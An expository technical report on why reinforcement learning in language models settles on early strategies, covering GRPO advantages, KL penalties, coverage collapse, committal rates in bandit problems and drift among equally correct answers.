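# Which strategies reinforcement learning finds first in language models, and why early finds persist

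## How a language model learns from its own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a question many times, a checker scores the answers, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's eventual behavior therefore depends on which answers it happened to give during training. For example, a model can solve a school arithmetic problem by writing a short program or by reasoning in words, and a model that has read plenty of both will sometimes use one and sometimes the other. After reinforcement learning, it may use only one. In an experiment in *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025), a small model switched to a single style of code within its first pass through the training problems.

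In this report, a strategy is a recognisable way of producing an answer that many individual answers share, such as a format, a method, an opening move or a trick. For example, answering in code and answering in words are two strategies for the same task. The base model is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, whether it has only been pretrained on large amounts of text or has also trained on worked examples. For every prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers y. This makes the model a policy, written π(y|x), and the probability of a strategy is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that use it. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is its score.

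Most research on this subject concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer and usually returns 1 or 0. The program may compare a final number with a known solution, run code against tests, or look for a required format.

### One training step

In each training step, the trainer takes a batch of prompts and samples several rollouts for each one from the current policy. The checker scores the rollouts. The trainer compares each score with the average for the same prompt and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make rollouts that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy.

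The methods that work like this form a family called policy gradient methods. An early and still basic member is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for neural networks in general. If J is the expected reward, the REINFORCE gradient is

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where the expectation E runs over answers sampled from the policy itself. The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. The factor in front of it sets how far to go, and in which sense: r is the reward, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward. An answer that scores above the baseline gets a push up, and an answer below it gets a push down. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected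 reward as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer just sampled. Subtracting it leaves the average direction unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

Much current work uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without this network: it samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their mean reward. It also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result is the advantage of rollout i:

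A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

In the version that scores only finished answers, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so the decision to write code gets as much credit as the name of a variable on the last line.

Mroueh (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the formula simplifies when rewards are 0 or 1. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer then has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). If two rollouts out of eight are correct, each of the two gets about +1.73 and each of the six failures about −0.58. When success is common, wrong answers get the larger weight. At p = 0.9, a correct answer gets only +0.33, while a wrong one gets −3.

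When the whole group succeeds or the whole group fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The advantage formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. For a prompt with success rate p, such a group occurs with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this probability formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each with 64 recorded attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 44% of the prompts would yield no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements.

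### What happens to a strategy that nobody samples

The same arithmetic applies to strategies. If a strategy has probability q under the current policy, the chance that a group of G independent rollouts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^G

| Probability of the strategy | Chance of appearing in 8 rollouts | Chance of appearing in 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
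| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

To be reinforced, a strategy has to succeed as well as appear in a rollout. If rollouts that use it succeed only a fraction s of the time, replacing q with qs in the formula gives the chance of seeing it succeed. A sound method that the model still executes badly may therefore appear mostly in failed rollouts, and when other rollouts in the group are correct, those failures lower the method's probability.

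A strategy missing from the group gets no direct credit, because the update sums only over sampled rollouts. Its probability can still change indirectly, but those changes don't reflect how good the strategy is. Probabilities must add up to one, so when sampled successes gain probability, other answers lose it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a correct strategy far rarer than one in G will mostly lose probability this way. A missing strategy can also gain, because pushing down sampled failures frees probability for all other answers. And since all answers share one set of parameters, training on one strategy may improve a related one.

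If no rollout earns a reward, training stalls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links this problem to sparse rewards, which are given only for complete success. A reward that gives partial credit can lead a model step by step towards an answer it would never have produced at the start.

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that stay the same whatever the model currently prefers, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) compares the two objectives. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y|x) over a fixed set of prompts and answers, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of answers drawn from π.

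In a very simple policy, each answer has one adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. A supervised example of answer y raises its score by 1 − π(y), where π(y) is the probability of y, so a rare answer gets nearly the full increase. If y earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, REINFORCE raises the score of y by π(y)(1 − π(y)) on average, which is π(y) times the supervised increase. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts therefore gets, on average, a thousandth of the supervised increase.

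GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which strengthens learning on prompts the model rarely solves. In large groups, the average push on a prompt with success rate p then grows with √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), making it about thirty times stronger at p = 0.001. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, and the hardest quarter reached a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, the division does not give extra weight to rare strategies among the correct answers. If nine rollouts out of ten are correct, eight in code and one in words, each correct answer gets the same advantage of one third.

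### The KL penalty

Many training recipes add a cost for moving the policy away from a fixed reference policy, usually the base model. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the objective becomes

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the expectation again runs over the policy's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose is to keep the model's language fluent and to discourage reward hacks, which are strategies that score well without doing the intended task.

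*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises this objective, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). Answers with equal rewards therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. If one correct answer was ten times as common as another before training, it is still ten times as common at the optimum, and neither disappears. Wrong answers nearly disappear, because with β = 0.05 the ratio of a correct answer's probability to a wrong one's grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million.

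That describes the optimum, which a training run of limited length may not reach. The penalty also does little to stop a policy from dropping a strategy, because it averages over the answers that the policy still gives. If a policy drops a strategy that had probability q in the base model and keeps the others in their old proportions, the penalty is β · log(1/(1 − q)). At β = 0.05, the penalty for dropping a strategy that supplied half of the base model's answers is 0.035, which a gain of four percentage points in the success rate more than offsets. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that it should be kept because it stabilises training and preserves some randomness in the answers.

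### Measuring success and variety

The usual measure of success is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score averages this over problems. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@64 of almost 1. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.50 on both.

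Reinforcement learning often, but not always, raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k for large k. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), training with DAPO lowered pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.483 in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but raised it from 0.633 to 0.642 in one with 4 billion. Answer length explains at least part of the difference. The larger model exceeded the length limit in 21.6% of its samples before training and 1.2% afterwards, so many of its early answers had run out of room.

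Pass@k counts solved problems but doesn't measure how the model solved them. Measuring that requires a notion of coverage, a word the literature uses in more than one sense, sometimes for pass@k itself. Two of these senses need separate names.

Response coverage is how readily a policy produces a best-scoring answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as the average over prompts of 1/π(Y*|x), where Y* is the set of best-scoring answers to prompt x. This is the expected number of samples needed to see one such answer, so a smaller number means better coverage. Hard prompts weigh heavily in the average. If one prompt needs 2 samples and another needs 1,000, the average is 501. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), a theoretical paper, constructs a problem with one hidden good answer, where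 a learner must draw roughly as many samples as the base model's coverage implies unless it searches the parameters by brute force, which takes exponential computation. Huang and colleagues add that the base model's figure applies only at the start of training, because later rollouts come from the trained policy, whose coverage may have become better or worse.

Solution coverage is the share of a problem's distinct valid solutions that appear in a fixed number of samples. Measuring it requires a task whose solutions can all be listed. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A solver lists every valid expression, treating reorderings as the same, and the researchers count how many appear in 320 samples. Between steps 50 and 150 of one training run, pass@1 rose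 from 0.051 to 0.323 while solution coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.152. Solution coverage can differ greatly from response coverage. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct solution to a puzzle with ten solutions has the best possible response coverage and a solution coverage of one tenth.

### Finding, dominating and locking in

There are three separate questions about a training run: which strategy the model finds first, which one comes to dominate, and whether that one stays dominant when a better alternative exists. A model can find a strategy through only a few rewarded rollouts, so which one it finds first depends heavily on what the base model already does and on luck. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, may also play a part. A strategy dominates when it supplies most of the rollouts, and a later strategy that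 succeeds more often can overtake an early one. Whether a dominant strategy appears to persist can depend on how long one watches the run, since some abilities appear suddenly after a long stretch without visible progress (grokking).

Lock-in occurs when an early strategy stays dominant although another available strategy earns at least as much reward. A narrower range of answers is weak evidence of lock-in. Zhao and colleagues trained a model that at first used both single and double quotation marks around the comments in its programs, and during reinforcement learning it settled on one kind. This loss of variety is harmless because no problem becomes harder to solve without the other kind. Losing a method could be harmful even if both methods currently earn the same reward, because the lost method might have worked on problems where the remaining one fails.

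Dominance by one strategy can also be the right result. If code solves more problems than words, training should lead the model to favor code. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the term strategy selection for a finer version of this, in which the model learns to match each kind of problem with the method that suits it. To tell lock-in from a correct choice, we need to know how much reward the neglected strategy would get if the model used it. This is hard to estimate from ordinary samples when the strategy has almost vanished from them. Zhou and Li avoid this problem by writing the first number and operation of a solution into the model's answer and letting the model finish it.

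## A toy problem in which a decent strategy hides a better one

In a toy problem with only a few strategies, we can calculate the reward each one would get, including those the policy rarely or never uses. We can then follow the policy through training and see why it misses the best strategy.

Suppose a policy chooses among a few strategies. Strategy i has one adjustable score θ_i, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities π_i. Let r_i be the average reward of rollouts that use strategy i, which is the strategy's success rate if the checker returns 1 or 0. The policy's expected reward is r̄ = Σ π_j r_j.

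Gradient ascent needs to know how r̄ responds to each logit. A small increase in θ_i raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other probability π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

∂r̄/∂θ_i = π_i(1 − π_i) r_i − Σ_{j≠i} π_i π_j r_j = π_i (r_i − r̄)

With learning rate α, the average REINFORCE update changes the logit of strategy i by α · π_i · (r_i − r̄). The difference r_i − r̄ is how much the strategy's reward exceeds the policy's current average, and π_i appears because the policy tries strategy i with probability π_i. If two strategies beat the average by the same margin and one is ten times as common, its logit increases ten times as much.

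### Three strategies

The toy problem has three strategies: a failing one with reward 0, a decent one with reward 0.6, and the best one with reward 1. The table shows the exact update for two policies, with a learning rate of 1.

| | Failing | Decent | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Policy A:** probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push on the logit | −0.0576 | +0.0482 | +0.0094 |
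| Change in log-probability | −0.010 | +0.096 | +0.057 |
| **Policy B:** probability | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Push on the logit | −0.0259 | +0.0238 | +0.0021 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.047 | +0.002 | −0.019 |

Policy A has an average reward of 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.064. The best strategy's reward exceeds that average by 0.936 and the decent one's by 0.536. But the policy uses the decent strategy nine times as often, so the decent strategy's logit rises about five times as fast.

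A strategy's logit can rise while its probability falls, because under the softmax its probability also depends on all the other logits. For a small step, the log-probability of a strategy changes by its own push minus the average push, Σ π_j × push_j. Under policy A the average push is −0.0474, because the failing strategy dominates it. Both working strategies therefore become more common, and the decent one does so faster.

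Under policy B, the average reward is 0.575 and the average push is +0.0214, nearly all of it from the decent strategy. The best strategy's logit rises by only 0.0021, which is 0.0193 less than the average push, so its probability falls by about 2% even though it has the highest reward of the three. The policy's average reward still rises because the decent strategy is replacing the failing one.

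These two policies do not belong to the same training run. If training starts from policy A and follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the probability of the best strategy rises to about 2.2%, then falls to about 1% while the decent strategy reaches 98%. After that, the best strategy's probability rises without falling again.

This last climb takes roughly ten times longer if the best strategy has become ten times rarer. When the failing strategy has almost gone, only two strategies matter. If p is the probability of the best one and Δ is its lead in reward, the two pushes are +p(1 − p)Δ and −p(1 − p)Δ, and p grows at the rate 2Δ·p²(1 − p)². With Δ = 0.4 and a learning rate of 1, p takes about 135 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, about 1,270 steps from 0.1%, and about 1.25 million from one in a million.

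GRPO changes the speed of this climb. Once only two reward values remain in a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels Δ, so a small lead has the same effect as a large one. But the best strategy still has to appear in a group to be reinforced, so with small groups the wait grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, as before.

### Coverage collapse

In the example above, the best strategy was rare from the beginning. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy can also start with a best answer that is easy to sample and then make it rare. In this process, which they call coverage collapse, response coverage (the expected number of samples needed to see a best-scoring answer) becomes exponentially worse while the expected reward keeps rising.

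The construction has a single prompt. Let ε, at most 1/64, be the accuracy that training should reach. The best answer has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and starts with probability 1/3. About 1/ε wrong answers, all with reward 0, share the remaining half of the probability. Each answer has its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient with a learning rate α of at most 1/5. At the start, seeing the best answer takes six samples on average.

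Now suppose that from step T onwards the policy stays within ε of the best possible reward. It cannot do this with the runner-up alone, which falls short by 3ε. Write E = e^{1/(4√ε)}. The theorem states that at some step before T, the expected number of samples needed to see the best answer lay between E/7 and 3E, and that

T ≥ E / (630 · α · √ε)

The expected reward rises at every step of the collapse.

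The proof compares the two good answers with the wrong ones. At first both gain on the wrong answers, but the runner-up is twice as common as the best answer, and its logit rises nearly twice as fast. Each wrong answer is so rare that its logit barely moves. The wrong answers lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit rises and the softmax scales everything else down, including the best answer. The runner-up's advantage over the wrong answers grows to the order of E. Throughout the collapse, the best answer's probability stays below about four times the total probability of the wrong answers, so it has nearly disappeared by the time they have.

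The result doesn't depend on sampling noise or shared parameters, because the construction has neither. The difficulty comes from the factor π_i. For policies like this one, the length of the gradient is at least the probability of the best answer times the remaining shortfall in reward. When that probability is one in a billion, this lower bound is close to zero, and the policy can stay on a nearly flat plateau far from the optimum. By contrast, 26 samples from the untrained base model would have a 99% chance of including the best answer.

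The theorem's bound on T grows rapidly as ε shrinks. At α = 1/5, it is about one step for ε = 0.01, about 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and about 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. This bound holds for every strength of KL penalty. Without a penalty, the paper proves a stronger bound of about 16 steps for ε = 0.01 and more than 10^25 for ε = 0.001. The bounds are therefore very large when the runner-up is nearly as good as the best answer. At ε = 0.001, the runner-up earns 0.997, so a policy stuck on it loses 0.3% of the reward. That loss is serious only if the last fraction of a percent matters, or if the lost answer would have been useful elsewhere.

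A plateau can also appear when the gap between the top two rewards is larger. To make the plateau easier to see, Huang and colleagues lowered the runner-up's reward to 0.8 and the best answer's starting probability to 1/16. REINFORCE with exact gradients and a weak KL penalty took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99.

### Why a penalty towards the base model does not help

One might expect a KL penalty to protect the best answer. In this construction it can't do so without also blocking the improvement.

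At the optimum of the penalised objective, each answer's probability is again proportional to its base probability times e^{r/β}, where β is the strength of the penalty. The base model gives the runner-up twice the probability of the best answer, so the optimal policy makes the best answer ½ · e^{3ε/β} times as likely as the runner-up. To come within ε of the best reward, the policy must give the best answer at least two thirds of the time, which makes it at least twice as likely as the runner-up. This requires e^{3ε/β} ≥ 4, or β ≤ 3ε/ln 4, which is about 2.2ε.

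A penalty that weak does little to prevent the collapse. It works like a bonus of β · ln(π_base/π) for an answer that has become rarer than it was in the base model. With ε = 0.001 and the strongest allowed β, a thousandfold drop in probability gives a bonus of only 0.015. The gradient then multiplies this bonus by the answer's current probability, by then tiny. The pull back towards the base model becomes significant only after the collapse.

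### Moving the reference

Huang and colleagues propose Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), which keeps the penalty strong but updates the reference policy every round. Each round takes the current policy π_t as the reference, and training aims for the policy that best balances reward against distance from it. That policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_t(y) · e^{ηr(y)}, where η = 1/β. The policy changes only modestly in each round, but the changes accumulate over many rounds.

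If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to π_base(y) · e^{tηr(y)}. For policy A with η = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the best strategy against the decent one by e^{0.4}, or about 1.5, however rare the best strategy is. The probability of the best strategy never falls, overtakes that of the decent one in the sixth round, and reaches 99.7% after twenty rounds. As with a fixed reference, answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions.

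Real training only approximates these targets, and errors can build up. The paper's central theorem bounds their effect. Let C be the base model's response coverage and T the number of rounds. If the KL divergence between each round's policy and its target is at most 1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)), the final policy falls short of the best reward by at most log(2C)/(ηT). On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best-scoring answer at least half as often as the base model did.

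With C = 6, η = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, this means 249 rounds, each accurate to within about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and "most prompts" means at least 80%. This accuracy is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the scheme worked with far less accurate rounds in the illustration above. On that problem, the policy reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps when it was reset every 10.

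The paper also bounds the number of gradient steps needed to meet the requirement with sampled answers when the policy's logits and the rewards are linear in the same fixed features. For a simplified version of PPO with resets, the bound grows with C/ε³, leaving out logarithmic factors and the scale of the features. This growth is polynomial, whereas REINFORCE can need exponentially many steps. The same bound holds for a version that also limits how much each rollout can count (clipping). For more general policies, the paper bounds the number of samples that the clipped version needs but not the number of gradient steps. Whether clipping alone would preserve coverage remains open.

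Some training recipes, including those for DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) and ProRL (a method for long training runs), already move the reference. But a typical recipe takes one to four gradient steps on each batch and uses a weak penalty or none. According to the theory, the penalty should be strong, and each round should have enough steps to come close to its target.

### What sampling adds

Real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, so chance can decide which strategy wins. Researchers often study this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives that arm's reward.

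The effect is clearest in natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax with one logit per arm, the exact natural update adds α · r_i to logit i. This update lacks the factor π_i, so a rare arm with a high reward gains probability relative to a common arm with a lower reward from the first step. An exact round of APMD makes the same update. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove that the shortfall under this update shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t. Under the plain softmax gradient, it shrinks only at a rate of 1/t.

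With sampled gradients, the ranking reverses. The learner receives only the reward of the arm it picked, so it estimates that arm's reward as r/π and every other arm's as zero. These estimates are right on average, but a single update can be very large. If policy A samples the decent strategy, a natural gradient update with learning rate 1 raises its logit by 0.6/0.09, or about 6.7. The decent strategy's probability jumps from 9% to almost 99%, and the best one's drops from 1% to 0.014%. The learner will now mostly sample the decent strategy, and every such sample raises its logit again. Mei and colleagues prove that sampled natural gradient has a nonzero probability of settling on any arm.

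Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Beyond variance reduction*, using a problem with two arms, worth 1 and 0. They ran natural policy gradient 100 times at each of three learning rates, with a baseline of −1. The share of runs that ended on the worthless arm rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

A baseline of −1 is below every reward, so the learner reinforces whatever it does. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. To separate its effect from that of noise, they used a problem with three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0, which the initial policy picked about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time, much like policy A. They took the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates and shifted it down or up by 0.5, which increases the variance by the same amount either way. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 arm, while every run with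 the higher one reached the best arm. Some runs failed even with the minimum-variance baseline, so reducing noise is not enough to ensure that the learner finds the best arm.

The safest choice is a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, because a sample of any arm then favors the best one. But setting it requires knowing those rewards in advance. The policy's average reward, which is roughly what GRPO subtracts, starts low and rises. It is 0.064 under policy A, so a sample of the decent strategy counts as a clear success, but 0.575 under policy B, where the same sample counts for almost nothing. In the three-arm experiment, runs that used the average reward as the baseline did reach the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

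### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues measure commitment by how fast a learner's probability of drawing an arm a, π_t(a), approaches 1 if it draws that arm at every step. The committal rate is the supremum of the values κ for which t^κ · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded, meaning that 1 − π_t(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ.

A learner can be certain of finding the best arm only if the committal rate of every worse arm is at most 1. The probability of drawing arm a at every step forever is π_1(a) · π_2(a) · π_3(a) · …, which stays above zero only if the sum of the gaps 1 − π_t(a) is finite. If the gaps shrink like 1/t, their sum is infinite and the learner will eventually try another arm, but if they shrink like 1/t², the sum is finite and the learner may draw arm a forever.

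Sampled natural gradient adds at least a fixed amount to an arm's logit each time it draws that arm and the reward is positive. The gap 1 − π(a) therefore shrinks exponentially, and the committal rate is infinite. In the plain softmax gradient, the update to a sampled arm's logit contains the factor 1 − π(a), so updates shrink as the policy commits, and the committal rate is exactly 1. A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient for finding the best arm, since a learner that never updates has a rate of zero and never finds it.

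Speed and certainty therefore conflict. Mei and colleagues show that if a learner commits to some worse arm as fast as it commits to the best one, it can't both be certain of reaching the best arm and converge faster than 1/t. This assumes that drawing the best arm never makes the learner less likely to choose it. One way round the conflict is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If a single run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues also suggest that the conflict explains why the results of PPO, which is related to natural policy gradient, depend so much on the random seed. However, their proofs cover only idealised updates in which each arm always gives the same reward.

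The learner can also avoid getting stuck on a decent arm by drawing arms from a separate distribution instead of from its own policy. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided that no arm's probability of being drawn shrinks too quickly and the learner reweights the results to correct for the different distribution. This is easy in a bandit with three arms, but a language model has too many possible answers to try each of them regularly.

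### Slow escape and permanent lock-in

The plain softmax gradient does not get stuck forever in these bandits. With sampled updates and a suitable learning rate, it converges in probability to the best arm, meaning that the chance of any given shortfall tends to zero. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* that later work extended this convergence to any constant learning rate. Apparent lock-in is therefore slow convergence, though a training run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps may be too short to show the difference. Chung and colleagues found that the plain gradient, too, could stay near a bad arm when they used a negative baseline, even though theory guarantees that it eventually escapes.

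The wait can be much longer when a task consists of many decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The policy starts out choosing all actions equally often, and training uses exact gradients. Learning the right action in one situation depends on having learned it in earlier ones, so the delays compound. The time needed to learn each main link is at least about the time needed two links earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one link takes 1,000 steps, the link two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the link four places later at least about 5.6 million. The total time grows faster than exponentially with the length of the planning horizon. Unlike in coverage collapse, the delay occurs even when the target is a modest accuracy, an average shortfall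 of 0.07. Natural policy gradient with exact updates avoids the problem.

These lower bounds describe problems designed to be hard, and a typical run may look quite different. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to also occur in more realistic settings because their construction is so simple, but their runs use only toy problems.

RLVR also has some protection against a collapse in coverage when rewards are 0 or 1. Every correct answer then gets the best score, so for a single prompt with its own logits, the expected reward equals the probability of giving a best-scoring answer, and coverage can't collapse while expected reward rises. The theorem applies only when there are at least three levels of reward, as with partial credit or scores from a human rater. The three-strategy example still applies to 0/1 rewards when the policy has to commit to a strategy without knowing whether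 it will work. The reward of 0.6 then represents a strategy that succeeds on 60% of attempts.

### When answers share parameters

A language model's answers share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so practice with a decent strategy may also improve a better one. But sharing can also keep the model from ever switching to the better strategy, when it would otherwise have switched after a long delay.

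Lin and colleagues show this with four arms and only two parameters, u and v. The arms have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and training uses exact gradients. In one version, the logits are:

| Reward of the arm | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2v | v | −u | 2u |

Raising v favors the arm worth 8 and lowers the logit of the arm worth 9 by twice as much. If training starts at u = 3 and v = 3, the policy picks the worst arm about 95% of the time and the arm worth 8 most of the rest. The gradient moves the policy towards the arm worth 8, which raises the reward but takes it further from the best arm. The policy ends up on a plateau with a reward of 8. Every direction from there leads through the worse arms, and no learning rate gets it out.

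If the arms worth 8 and 7 swap their logits, the policy reaches the best arm from every starting point, given a suitable learning rate. The swap changes which arms rise and fall together, but not the rewards or the number of parameters. After the swap, some setting of u and v ranks the four arms in the order of their rewards, which no setting could do before.

A correct ranking does not guarantee that plain gradient ascent succeeds. In another example from the same paper, with three arms, the two parameters can reproduce the rewards exactly, but plain gradient ascent still fails from some starting points. That example meets the conditions under which Huang and colleagues proved that PPO with reference resets finds a near-optimal policy with high probability. In this setting, moving the reference can therefore lead to success where plain gradient ascent would fail permanently.

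Both results assume fixed features, but training a language model changes its internal features. Huang and colleagues also treat each answer as a single unit, although a model writes it token by token. Whether a decent strategy suppresses a better one in a real model depends on how the two overlap inside the network, which we can only learn by experiment.

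## When several strategies are equally correct

In the toy problem above, the strategy that disappeared had a higher reward than the one that replaced it. Often, though, competing strategies earn the same reward. For example, if a checker compares only the final number, a correct answer in code and a correct answer in words both earn a reward of 1.

Lochab and colleagues show that when several strategies are equally correct, they all score the same on the training objective. With 0/1 rewards, a policy's expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of its correct answers, so moving probability from one correct answer to another doesn't change it. A policy that always gives the same correct answer earns the full reward of 1, and so does a policy that divides its answers equally among ten correct ones. Which correct strategies the policy keeps therefore depends on how training moves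 probability around.

### How a small lead grows

Lochab and colleagues describe a four-step feedback loop that begins with unequal sampling. A more probable strategy usually supplies more of the correct rollouts, and chance often makes the numbers unequal even when the probabilities are the same. If two strategies are equally likely and a group contains six correct rollouts, each strategy supplies three only 31% of the time.

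Unequal updates follow. GRPO gives every correct rollout the same advantage, which we can call A⁺, so a strategy with more correct rollouts gets a larger total push. On average, the push on a strategy's logit is proportional to its probability. The ratio between two correct strategies then grows. If their probabilities are π₁ and π₂, and α is the learning rate, the average change in one step is

Δ log(π₁/π₂) = α · A⁺ · (π₁ − π₂)

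The more common strategy's lead grows, and each increase speeds up the next. In the last step, the rarer strategy falls to an average of well below one rollout per group and, as explained earlier, mostly loses probability from then on.

To watch the loop directly, Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps. They ran each starting condition with five random seeds.

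| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Output that came to dominate | Remaining entropy of the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five runs | 16% of the maximum |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five runs | 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. If the two losing outputs split the rest equally, an entropy of 16% means the leading output makes up about 96% of the correct answers, and 32% means it makes up about 91%. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the success rate alone would have looked normal.

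Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) had already proved a general version in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. Their bandit has any number of equally good arms and one bad arm. Without a KL penalty and with a small enough learning rate, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up on a single good arm with probability 1. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training and gives no bound on how long this takes. If REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good arms keep their starting proportions, as at the optimum described earlier.

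### Drift without a favorite

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) reach a different conclusion about GRPO in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*. In their analysis, the ratio between two correct strategies stays constant on average, and variety disappears only because random sampling moves the ratio up and down until one strategy has taken over. They do find self-reinforcing growth in STaR, a method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them.

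They compare this process with the Wright–Fisher model, which biologists use to study how variants of a gene spread by chance. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* explains the model with colored balls. Suppose a bag holds six red balls and four blue ones. You draw a ball, put a new ball of the same color into a second bag, and return the original to the first. After ten draws, the second bag holds the next generation.

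On average, the new bag has six red balls, but it has exactly six only 25% of the time. If it has seven, the next bag will have seven on average, because each bag depends only on the one before it. Sooner or later a bag contains only one color, and every later bag will be the same. *Structural Drift* (2010) describes this as a random walk with two end states that it cannot leave. Biologists call these states fixation, when a variant has taken over, and loss, when it has disappeared. Neither color has an advantage, so the chance that red takes over equals its starting share, 60%.

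Larger populations drift more slowly. With N balls, the chance that two draws show different colors falls by an average of 1/N per generation. Reinforcement learning also shifts the policy only slightly with each update, whereas each new bag completely replaces the old one. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) suggests that fixation by drift could also explain other reports of lost variety in language models.

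Drift and self-reinforcement differ in how often the initially most common strategy wins. Under drift alone, a strategy that starts with 60% of the correct answers takes over in 60% of runs. Under self-reinforcement, it takes over nearly every time, unless sampling noise is large. The toy experiment fits self-reinforcement. With a starting ratio of 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, the leading strategy began with 41% of the correct probability and won all five runs, which would happen only about 1% of the time under drift alone. But the experiment used a softmax policy with one logit per output, which builds in self-reinforcement.

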